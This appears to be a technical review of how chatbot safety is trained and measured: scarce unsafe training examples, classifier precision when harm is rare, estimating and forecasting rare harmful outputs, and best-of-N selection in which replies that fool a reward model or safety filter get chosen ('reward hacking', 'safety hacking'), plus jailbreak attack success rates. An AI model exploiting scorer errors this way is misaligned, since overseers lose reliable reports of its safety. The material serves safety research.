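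Chen and colleagues train on a safe reference reply for every harmful prompt, keep only the replies with the largest contrasts in each group, and reward helpfulness separately on harmless prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the average error, which combines harmful replies and needless refusals, was 15.5% with plain GRPO, 1.9% with their full method, and 4.7% with their method without the reference replies. Three other methods that try to repair the missing signal without supplying safe replies had errors of 16.1% to 16.5%. The reference replies therefore seem to have helped, but a version with only the contrast filter reached 5.2%, so they can't account for most of the improvement.

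Replacing a yes-or-no reward with a graded score doesn't necessarily help. Suppose seven safe replies score 0.96 and an equally safe one scores 0.95. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the reply that scored 0.95 has an advantage of −2.6, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1, because the small difference in scores is divided by a standard deviation that is also small.

Even a group with mixed rewards can miss the harm that matters. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied rare correct solutions to mathematics problems, but their formula also works for rare kinds of unsafe reply. Let $\tau$ be the probability of the rare kind, which is part of the total unsafe probability $p$. The chance that a group gives a signal but contains no reply of the rare kind is

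$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

The first term counts all groups without the rare kind. The other two remove groups in which the replies are all unsafe or all safe. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe. Most are insults, but one reply in 1,000 cheerfully approves of something dishonest, as in the shopper's case. With groups of eight, 34% of groups give a signal, and 98% of those contain no reply that approves of dishonesty. Training could remove most of the insults and raise the average reward while including very few examples of the subtler fault.

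### Most of the flagged replies would be safe

When unsafe replies are rare, most of the replies a classifier flags can be safe, even if the classifier is fairly accurate. Suppose a classifier is right 79% of the time on both safe and unsafe replies, and 0.6% of replies are unsafe. Out of 10,000 replies, 60 are unsafe, and the classifier flags 47 of them. It also flags 21% of the 9,940 safe replies, which is 2,087, so only about 2% of the flagged replies are unsafe.

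Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, give the general formula. If $p$ is the share of unsafe replies, $R$ the share of them that the classifier flags, and $F$ the share of safe replies that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

The 79% figure is the accuracy of Das and Srihari's reranker on ProsocialDialog, rounded from 79.2%. The calculation assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on both classes and that its accuracy carries over to ordinary chatbot replies. Either assumption could be wrong. The false alarm rate is probably lower in casual conversation, where fewer replies touch on anything sensitive. The table keeps recall at 79% and varies the other two numbers.

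| False alarm rate | 40% of replies unsafe | 2.4% unsafe | 0.6% unsafe | 0.01% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 71% | 8% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 98% | 66% | 32% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 95% | 83% | 7% |

A classifier that is adequate at the start of training can therefore become nearly useless once unsafe replies are rare. When 40% of replies are unsafe, as with the early BlenderBot on toxic prompts, most of the replies flagged by even the worst classifier in the table are harmful. But if only one reply in 10,000 is unsafe, 93% of the replies that the best classifier flags are safe.

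A test on harmful conversations can hide how often a classifier's flags would be wrong when unsafe messages are rare. In Dinan and colleagues' comparison, 43% of the messages were unsafe and 70% of the safety classifier's flags were correct. If only 0.6% of the messages were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, addresses this by reporting precision at assumed rates of 1%, 5% and 10% harmful text as well as on its balanced test sets.

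Huang and colleagues measured the effect on real data from a different field. Their program searched stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, and they checked its results against an official calendar. When they ran it only on the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, all the events it detected were real. When they ran it on a range of working days that might contain an inflation report, about 10% of the dates had an announcement, and 18.3% of the detected events were real. Averaging the program's precision on the two easier sets of dates would have given an estimate of 95.5% for this one, while the formula predicted 17.7%.

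Nobody could have seen this from the resulting dataset without the official calendar, because the false events are the ones the program couldn't distinguish from real ones. A developer who trains on classifier-chosen negatives has the same problem. A practical solution is for people to check a random sample of the flagged replies, since checking all of them is expensive. At a precision of 2.2%, people would have to read about 45,000 flagged replies to find 1,000 unsafe ones, though that is still fewer than the 167,000 they would have to read without the classifier.

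### Rare harmful answers still occur

A model can produce too few unsafe replies to train on and still be unsafe in use. If a million people send a request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, about 100 of them receive one. Small tests usually miss failures this rare. If a developer samples $n$ replies and all are safe, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because a model with that rate would produce $n$ safe replies about 5% of the time. With 1,000 safe replies, the developer can rule out only rates above about 0.3%.

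In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. They first used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer to each request. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model's full distribution. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

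| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe with greedy decoding, although they differ by ten percentage points in the last column. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, gave a harmful answer to one request with greedy decoding and to about 56 with repeated sampling.

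Counting requests with at least one harmful answer makes the result very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear in the last column even for a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is much more accurate than this. Only 17.9% of requests had an answer marked as harmful, so if false alarms are spread evenly over the requests, they affect at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers. The same error rate would explain at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, but the judge may make more mistakes on a model that refuses less clearly.

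Small changes in a request's wording can also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. A developer looking for negatives would need an average of about a million samples with the original wording, but only about five with the paraphrase. When the researchers sampled from the paraphrases with the highest estimated risk, harmful answers appeared sooner.

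### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain why plain sampling fails for very rare outputs. If an output's probability is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples will almost always include no instances of it. The estimate is then zero, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or far smaller.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from a different model, one that gives harmful answers much more often, and then correcting for the difference. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the unsafe model gives it. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers from the unsafe model, the estimate is

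$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

The ratio reduces the weight of answers that the unsafe model gives more often than the chatbot does. Suppose the unsafe model answers a request harmfully half of the time, and is 5,000 times as likely as the chatbot to give each harmful answer. In 500 samples from the unsafe model, about 250 are harmful, and each adds 1/5,000 to the sum. Dividing the total of 0.05 by 500 gives 0.0001, the chatbot's actual probability of answering harmfully. If the 500 samples came from the chatbot instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

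The weights of real harmful answers vary widely, so the method is less precise than in this example. Angell and colleagues still matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used the method to estimate how often two models flatter users or make things up, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rarest.

The method has three requirements. The developer needs the probability of each answer under both models, which users of a commercial chatbot usually can't get. The unsafe model must be able to produce every harmful answer the chatbot might give, because the estimate will leave out any kind of harm that the unsafe model almost never produces. The judge must also detect the harm in these answers, because any harm it misses adds nothing to the estimate.

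### Forecasting failures before they appear

An estimate for one request doesn't tell a developer what will happen across millions of different ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended the sampling formula to requests with different probabilities $p_i$. The chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of $n$ requests once is

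$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If all the probabilities are equal, this is the same as $1-(1-p)^n$. In practice, much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in the test. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, they assume that

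$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They find the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a probability of about $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has about $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous request in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 has about 1.7%.

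To check such forecasts, they generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to write a particular sentence with instructions. When they used tests of 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test requests instead of only the highest values, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

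Most of these tests measured one fixed sentence rather than harmful answers in general. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half of the time. The forecasts also rely on future requests resembling the test requests, so they can't account for attackers who change their approach when the model refuses.

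### Where else can the negatives come from?

A developer whose chatbot rarely writes anything unsafe has four main ways to get negative examples. Each means giving up ordinary messages, replies in the chatbot's own words, or a reasonable cost.

| Source of negatives | User's message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | Ordinary | The chatbot's own |
| Adversarial conversations | Designed to provoke | The chatbot's own |
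| Unsafe generator | Ordinary | Another model's |
| Reweighted samples | Ordinary | Another model's, weighted by the chatbot's probabilities |

Taking more samples is the most realistic option, because the negatives are replies that users would see. But the number of samples needed per negative rises in proportion to $1/p$, and so does the number of false alarms per real negative. This makes it a reasonable choice when $p$ is 2.4% but a poor one when it is 0.01%. Collecting the negatives early requires fewer samples. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes using the fine-tuned model's own answers to unsafe requests as the rejected replies, before preference training has taught the model to refuse them. These negatives become less representative as the model changes.

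Adversarial conversations raise the rate of unsafe replies while keeping the chatbot's own style. The increase can be modest, as BlenderBot 3's rate in such conversations was only four times its ordinary rate, but attacks aimed at a particular model's weaknesses can raise it further. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* describes collecting such prompts by attacking the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. However, the model may learn to be careful only when a message looks like an attack. The shopper's message doesn't look like one, so training on attacks may do little to stop the chatbot from cheerfully approving of small dishonesty.

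Developers can also put forbidden content in the earlier turns of a training conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this and training only on the last turn, where the model recovers and refuses to continue. This prepares the model for situations it would almost never reach by itself, and it doesn't require negative examples.

An unsafe generator can produce as many bad replies as the developer wants, however safe the chatbot has become. When Das and Srihari removed parts of their method, removing this generator made the most difference. But its replies may be unlike anything the chatbot would say. Das and Srihari compare the generator's replies with 100 random ProsocialDialog utterances labelled "needs intervention" and keep the most similar ones as negative examples. Those utterances come from the problematic speaker, so the chosen replies may resemble a problematic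 user's messages more than a chatbot's unsafe replies.

The chatbot may also learn to avoid the generator's style instead of the harm. Wang and colleagues suspect the same shortcut in mixed preference pairs. A developer can check for this risk by training a simple classifier to tell the generator's harmless replies from the chatbot's. If the classifier can do this easily, the chatbot can probably learn the difference too.

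Reweighting could make an unsafe model's replies more realistic. The ratio $\pi/q$ from importance sampling shows which of them the chatbot might actually write, so a developer could give those more influence in training. The raw ratios are tiny, but dividing each by their sum preserves their proportions. Angell and colleagues used the ratios only to measure risk, so it's unclear how well this would work in training. One likely difficulty is that a few replies would dominate. If one of five harmful replies has 90% of the total weight and the other four share the rest equally, the effective number of samples is

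$$\frac{1}{0.9^2 + 4 \times 0.025^2} \approx 1.2$$

The developer would have generated five negatives but gotten the benefit of little more than one. Generating more replies would help, but their weights might also be negligible if the unsafe model's harmful replies are very different from the chatbot's.

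## Does sampling more candidates make the chosen reply safer?

Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is safe, but it also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. The outcome depends partly on how the system uses the scores. It can send the candidate with the highest safety score, or discard those that fail a safety threshold and send the best of the rest, as LaMDA did.

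### Choosing the highest safety score

With a modest number of candidates, choosing the reply with the highest safety score can make a chatbot much safer. In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small Llama Guard classifier to choose among replies from Llama 3 8B under attack. The attack success rate fell from 66% to 28.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 90% to 58% on another, with diminishing returns as the researchers used more computation.

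Sampling more candidates can make the chosen reply worse. The candidate with the highest score is often one that the scorer has overrated, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a candidate. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in best-of-$N$ in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It is the same effect as the winner's curse in auctions, where bidders can only estimate what an item is worth and the winner is often the one who overestimated it most.

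For example, sort all the replies a chatbot could give to one message by safety score, so that each has a rank $u$ from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The rank of the best of $N$ random replies has the probability density $N u^{N-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $N$ grows. Suppose a reply of rank $u$ is safe with probability $u$, except that the top 1% are all harmful replies that the classifier has misjudged. The chance that the chosen reply is safe is then

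$$\int_0^{0.99} u \cdot N u^{N-1}\, du = \frac{N}{N+1}\, 0.99^{N+1}$$

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen reply is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

The chosen reply is safest with about ten candidates here, and with 100 it is less safe than a random reply. Its score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think the replies were steadily getting safer.

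Khalaf and colleagues call the point where true quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. They describe four possible patterns as $N$ grows: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their claim that quality can change direction at most once, whatever the relation between score and quality, is too general. If the only good replies were those scoring between the 60th and 70th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%, the chosen reply would be good 10% of the time with one candidate, 13% with two, 3% with ten and 63% with 1,000. Developers should therefore test a wide range of $N$ instead of stopping at the first peak.

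### Relying less on the score

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the best $N$. It needs a sample of replies with both the scorer's ratings and true ratings, which could come from people or a more capable judge. It uses these to calculate how the expected true rating changes with $N$ and to find the $N$ at which that rating stops rising.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-$N$, which draws the reply at random but favours high scores:

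$$P(\text{send reply } i) = \frac{\exp(\lambda s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda s_j)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of reply $i$. When $\lambda$ is 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-$N$. With the prosociality scores of the four replies to the dishonest shopper, a $\lambda$ of 5 gives the honest reply an 88% chance, the evasive one 7%, the insulting one 3% and the approving one 1%. Choosing this way reduces the harm from replies that the classifier scores too highly, but the chatbot would insult the shopper or approve of his plan about once in 20 times, even though the classifier scored those replies correctly.

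Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 replies to a single prompt, deliberately making some of the highest scores misleading. When only the top 5% of scores were misleading, the tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-$N$ once there were around 50 candidates. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which they treated as the source of true reward. With some of the small models, true reward rose and then fell as candidates were added, and tuning recovered the peak. Where a small model consistently disagreed with the larger one, not reranking at all worked best.

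These experiments measured general quality. Tuning $N$ for safety would require reliable labels for the highest-scoring replies, and a small random sample contains few of them. If a developer labels 200 random replies to choose between $N = 10$ and $N = 100$, only about two will be from the top 1%.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid the need for true ratings by penalizing unusual replies. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for the chatbot's ordinary replies. The network's prediction error $\alpha$ is low for familiar kinds of reply and high for strange ones, so they subtract it from the reward:

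$$\text{score}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y)$$

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning tasks, where each answer is either right or wrong. The table compares accuracy at the best number of candidates with accuracy at 512. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a more varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Answer chosen by | GSM8K, best $N$ | GSM8K, $N = 512$ | BIG-Bench Hard, best $N$ | BIG-Bench Hard, $N = 512$ |
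|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the least unusual answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made results worse.

It is unclear how well this would work for safety. The method relies on typical replies being trustworthy, which makes sense when the model usually reasons correctly. But the small chatbot COSMO readily approved of the shopper's plan. If it typically approves, a penalty on unusual replies would favour "That's a good idea" over an objection.

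### Ranking replies by how users react

A scorer can also be accurate at predicting something other than safety. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot's public deployment to train classifiers that each predicted a user reaction, such as whether the user would answer, or whether the answer would be long or joyful. A 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the best predicted reaction.

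Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies. The second column gives the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. A language model labelled whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| Reaction used for ranking | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly |
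|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking users is one way to get an answer from them. The version that sought long answers won the most comparisons but was more often unfriendly, so people can prefer a version overall even when it is worse in some respect. Ranking by joy halved the share of controversial replies.

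The percentages are consistent with about 200 replies per version. If those replies are independent, the fall from 17% to 8.5% is more than two standard errors, while the rise to 24.5% is slightly less than two. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that gives fewer controversial replies may be avoiding serious subjects such as social injustice, so a lower percentage is not always an improvement.

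### When harmful replies pass the filter

A system that filters for safety and then ranks by quality can also get worse as it draws more candidates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses what happens when the filter makes mistakes. The candidates that pass are either safe (set $A$) or unsafe but wrongly accepted (set $B$). Safety hacking occurs when the system sends a reply from $B$. If no candidate passes, the system sends no reply, which doesn't count as safety hacking.

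Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single sampled reply is in $A$ and has a quality score above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for $B$. With $N$ independent candidates,

$$P(\text{send a reply from } B) \ge \left(1-\Psi_A(t)\right)^N - \left(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\right)^N$$

The first term is the probability that no safe accepted candidate scores above $t$. The second term subtracts the cases in which no false acceptance scores above $t$ either. The difference is the probability that at least one false acceptance scores above $t$ and no safe accepted candidate does, in which case the chosen reply must be a false acceptance. The bound holds for every $t$, so it is strongest at the $t$ that maximizes the right-hand side.

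Suppose 1% of sampled replies are false acceptances that outscore every safe reply. If $t$ is the highest score any safe reply can get, $\Psi_A(t)$ is 0 and $\Psi_B(t)$ is 0.01, so the bound becomes

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

If one reply in 100 is harmful but passes the filter, the chance that at least one of $N$ independently sampled candidates is such a reply is 1% for $N = 1$, 63% for $N = 100$ and 99% for $N = 500$. A better filter raises the number of candidates needed to reach the same risk. If only one reply in 10,000 is harmful but passes, the chance reaches 63% at $N = 10{,}000$. Wachi and colleagues prove that a large enough search can almost always end in a harmful reply even when the average errors of both the filter and the quality scorer are arbitrarily small.

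When the quality scorer favours safe replies, sampling more candidates lowers the upper bound on the chance of sending a harmful one. Suppose 1% of sampled replies are safe, pass the filter and outscore every harmful reply that the filter misses. The system can then send a harmful reply only if none of its $N$ candidates is one of these safe replies. The probability of that is $0.99^N$, which is 37% at $N = 100$ and less than 1% at $N = 500$. With a large $N$, the outcome depends on whether safe replies or missed harmful ones get the highest quality scores, even if the filter lets through the same share of harmful replies in both cases.

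In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of replies are safe and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The harmful replies have lower true quality, but the quality scorer's errors are spread five times as widely for them as for the safe ones. The share of sent replies that are harmful rises from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors are equally spread in both groups, that share falls to zero by 32 candidates.

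### The same candidates with two quality scorers

Wachi and colleagues also tested real models, sampling 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. They used Llama Guard to filter the replies, accepting those it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. They scored quality with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, used separately, and checked whether the chosen replies were harmful with a different classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark.

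A harmful reply can be chosen either because no safe candidate passed the filter or because a harmful one scored higher on quality than the safe ones that passed. The percentages leave out cases in which no candidate passed, and the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | $N = 1$ | $N = 256$, Beaver | $N = 256$, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply chosen | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
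| No safe candidate passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Harmful candidate outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

With more candidates, the filter almost always had a safe reply to pass on. When Beaver was the quality scorer, its ranking more than cancelled this benefit. With Skywork, harmful replies won less often, so their total fell. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels were identical in both cases, so only the quality scorer can explain the difference.

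Beaver was probably a poor choice because it comes from SafeRLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the one that complies most fully. In the experiment, harmful replies that passed the filter were more likely than safe ones to get very high scores from Beaver, but less likely to get them from Skywork. A language model that judged safety and helpfulness together also gave lower ratings to the replies chosen with Beaver as $N$ grew, even though their Beaver scores kept rising.

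The pattern was similar with another filter, ShieldGemma. When Beaver ranked the replies, the harmful share rose from 12.1% with one candidate to 14.8% with 256. These figures exclude cases where ShieldGemma rejected every candidate, which happened 14.2% of the time with one candidate and 1.3% with 256. When those cases are included in the total, the harmful share rises from about 10.4% to 14.6%, so users would see a larger change than the first figures suggest.

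All the test prompts were harmful requests, so these rates would be much lower in ordinary conversation. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some replies it labelled harmful may have been acceptable. With Skywork, harmful replies might not keep declining beyond 256 candidates, because a larger search could still find rare ones that Skywork wrongly scores very highly.

### Limiting how strongly the ranking selects

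One remedy is to keep the choice closer to a random draw from the accepted candidates. Wachi and colleagues give each accepted candidate a weight

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(y) - \theta}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r(y)$ is its quality score, limited to a fixed range, and $\theta$ is set so that the average weight is 1. They then draw the reply at random according to these weights. A larger $\beta$ makes the weights more equal. If the quality scores span a range $R$, no weight can exceed $1 + R/\beta$. So if false acceptances make up a share $\kappa$ of the accepted replies, they can make up at most $\kappa(1 + R/\beta)$ of the replies sent, however many candidates the system draws. In the simulation, $\kappa$ is 2.5%, $R$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 1, which gives a limit of 12.5%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%.

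Limiting the ranking can't remove errors that the filter has already made. The method uses only the fact that a reply passed and its quality score, and neither shows whether the filter accepted it by mistake. Even with equal weights, the system would send harmful replies at the rate $\kappa$. Limiting the ranking also loses some of the benefit when the quality scorer is good. With Skywork and 256 candidates, the weighted method chose harmful replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary ranking.

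Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, evaluate best-of-$N$ more favourably. Block and other co-authors had earlier shown that it can be worse than more complicated methods when the goal is a high average reward. Sriraman and Block instead consider the win rate, the probability that the chosen reply is better than a random reply from the same chatbot, with a tie counted as half a win. They argue that the win rate is a more natural goal when people only compare replies in pairs.

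They measure the scorer's error $\varepsilon$ as the probability that it puts a random pair of replies in the wrong order, with partial errors for ties. Apart from constants and logarithms, best-of-$N$ falls short of a better chatbot's win rate by at most

$$N\varepsilon + D_N$$

The first term is the loss from reward hacking, which grows with $N$. The second measures how much of the better chatbot's behaviour $N$ samples cannot reproduce, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. At the best $N$, no method that only samples and scores replies can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

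The result helps explain why best-of-$N$ works well in practice, but only if $N$ is tuned. It is also of little use for judging rare harm. If one chosen reply in 1,000 is disastrous, it lowers the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, the same as a slightly dull reply would. An average of true rewards could give a disaster much more weight.

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple variant whose guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. It sends a random reply from the top $1/M$ of the candidates. With 100 candidates and $M = 10$, it chooses at random among the ten best. If a safety filter comes first, the share of false acceptances can grow at most $M$-fold. With $M = 10$, if 1% of the accepted candidates are false acceptances, at most 10% of the replies sent could be, even with 10,000 candidates.

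### Putting the cost of harm into the score

When a system filters first, its quality scorer ignores how close a reply came to failing the filter. Lagrangian methods, named after a standard technique for optimization under constraints, replace the filter with a penalty for harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank replies by

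$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

where $r$ is a helpfulness score and $c$ is a cost that rises with harm. Suppose the shopper's approving reply has a helpfulness of 3.75 and a cost of 0.92, and the honest reply has 3.70 and 0.05. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.06 puts the honest reply first.

The developer sets a limit for the average cost instead of guessing $\lambda$. A program samples replies to a small set of prompts and estimates the average cost for different values of $\lambda$. Because the average cost falls as $\lambda$ rises, a binary search quickly finds the smallest value that meets the limit. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, that value was 0.6.

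Chittepu and colleagues tested the resulting best-of-$N$ ranking on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. One pair of scoring models rated its replies more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless, without any retraining of the chatbot, though SafeRLHF did better overall. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the replies were nearly the same whether $\lambda$ was 0, 0.6 or 2. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini tending to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. The scoring models may also share some preferences with the models that chose the replies, which is another possible explanation. Human ratings could help decide between these explanations.

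The limit also applies only to the average. If 99 replies each have a cost of −1 and one very harmful reply has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) reports that, in practice, Lagrangian versions of best-of-$N$ and beam search could reach a reasonable average cost, but all of them failed to meet the paper's safety constraints.

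Sampling a few candidates and penalising harm can still be useful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports more than 90% safe replies with ten candidates and a fixed penalty for exceeding a harm limit, compared with 60% for SafeRLHF. It also warns that if the reward and cost models make errors, increasing the number of candidates, $N$, may no longer lead to the best reply. Raising the penalty weight, $\lambda$, doesn't solve this, because a harmful reply that the cost model scores as safe receives almost no penalty. Even with a very large $\lambda$, sampling many candidates again tends to select replies whose harm the cost model underestimates.
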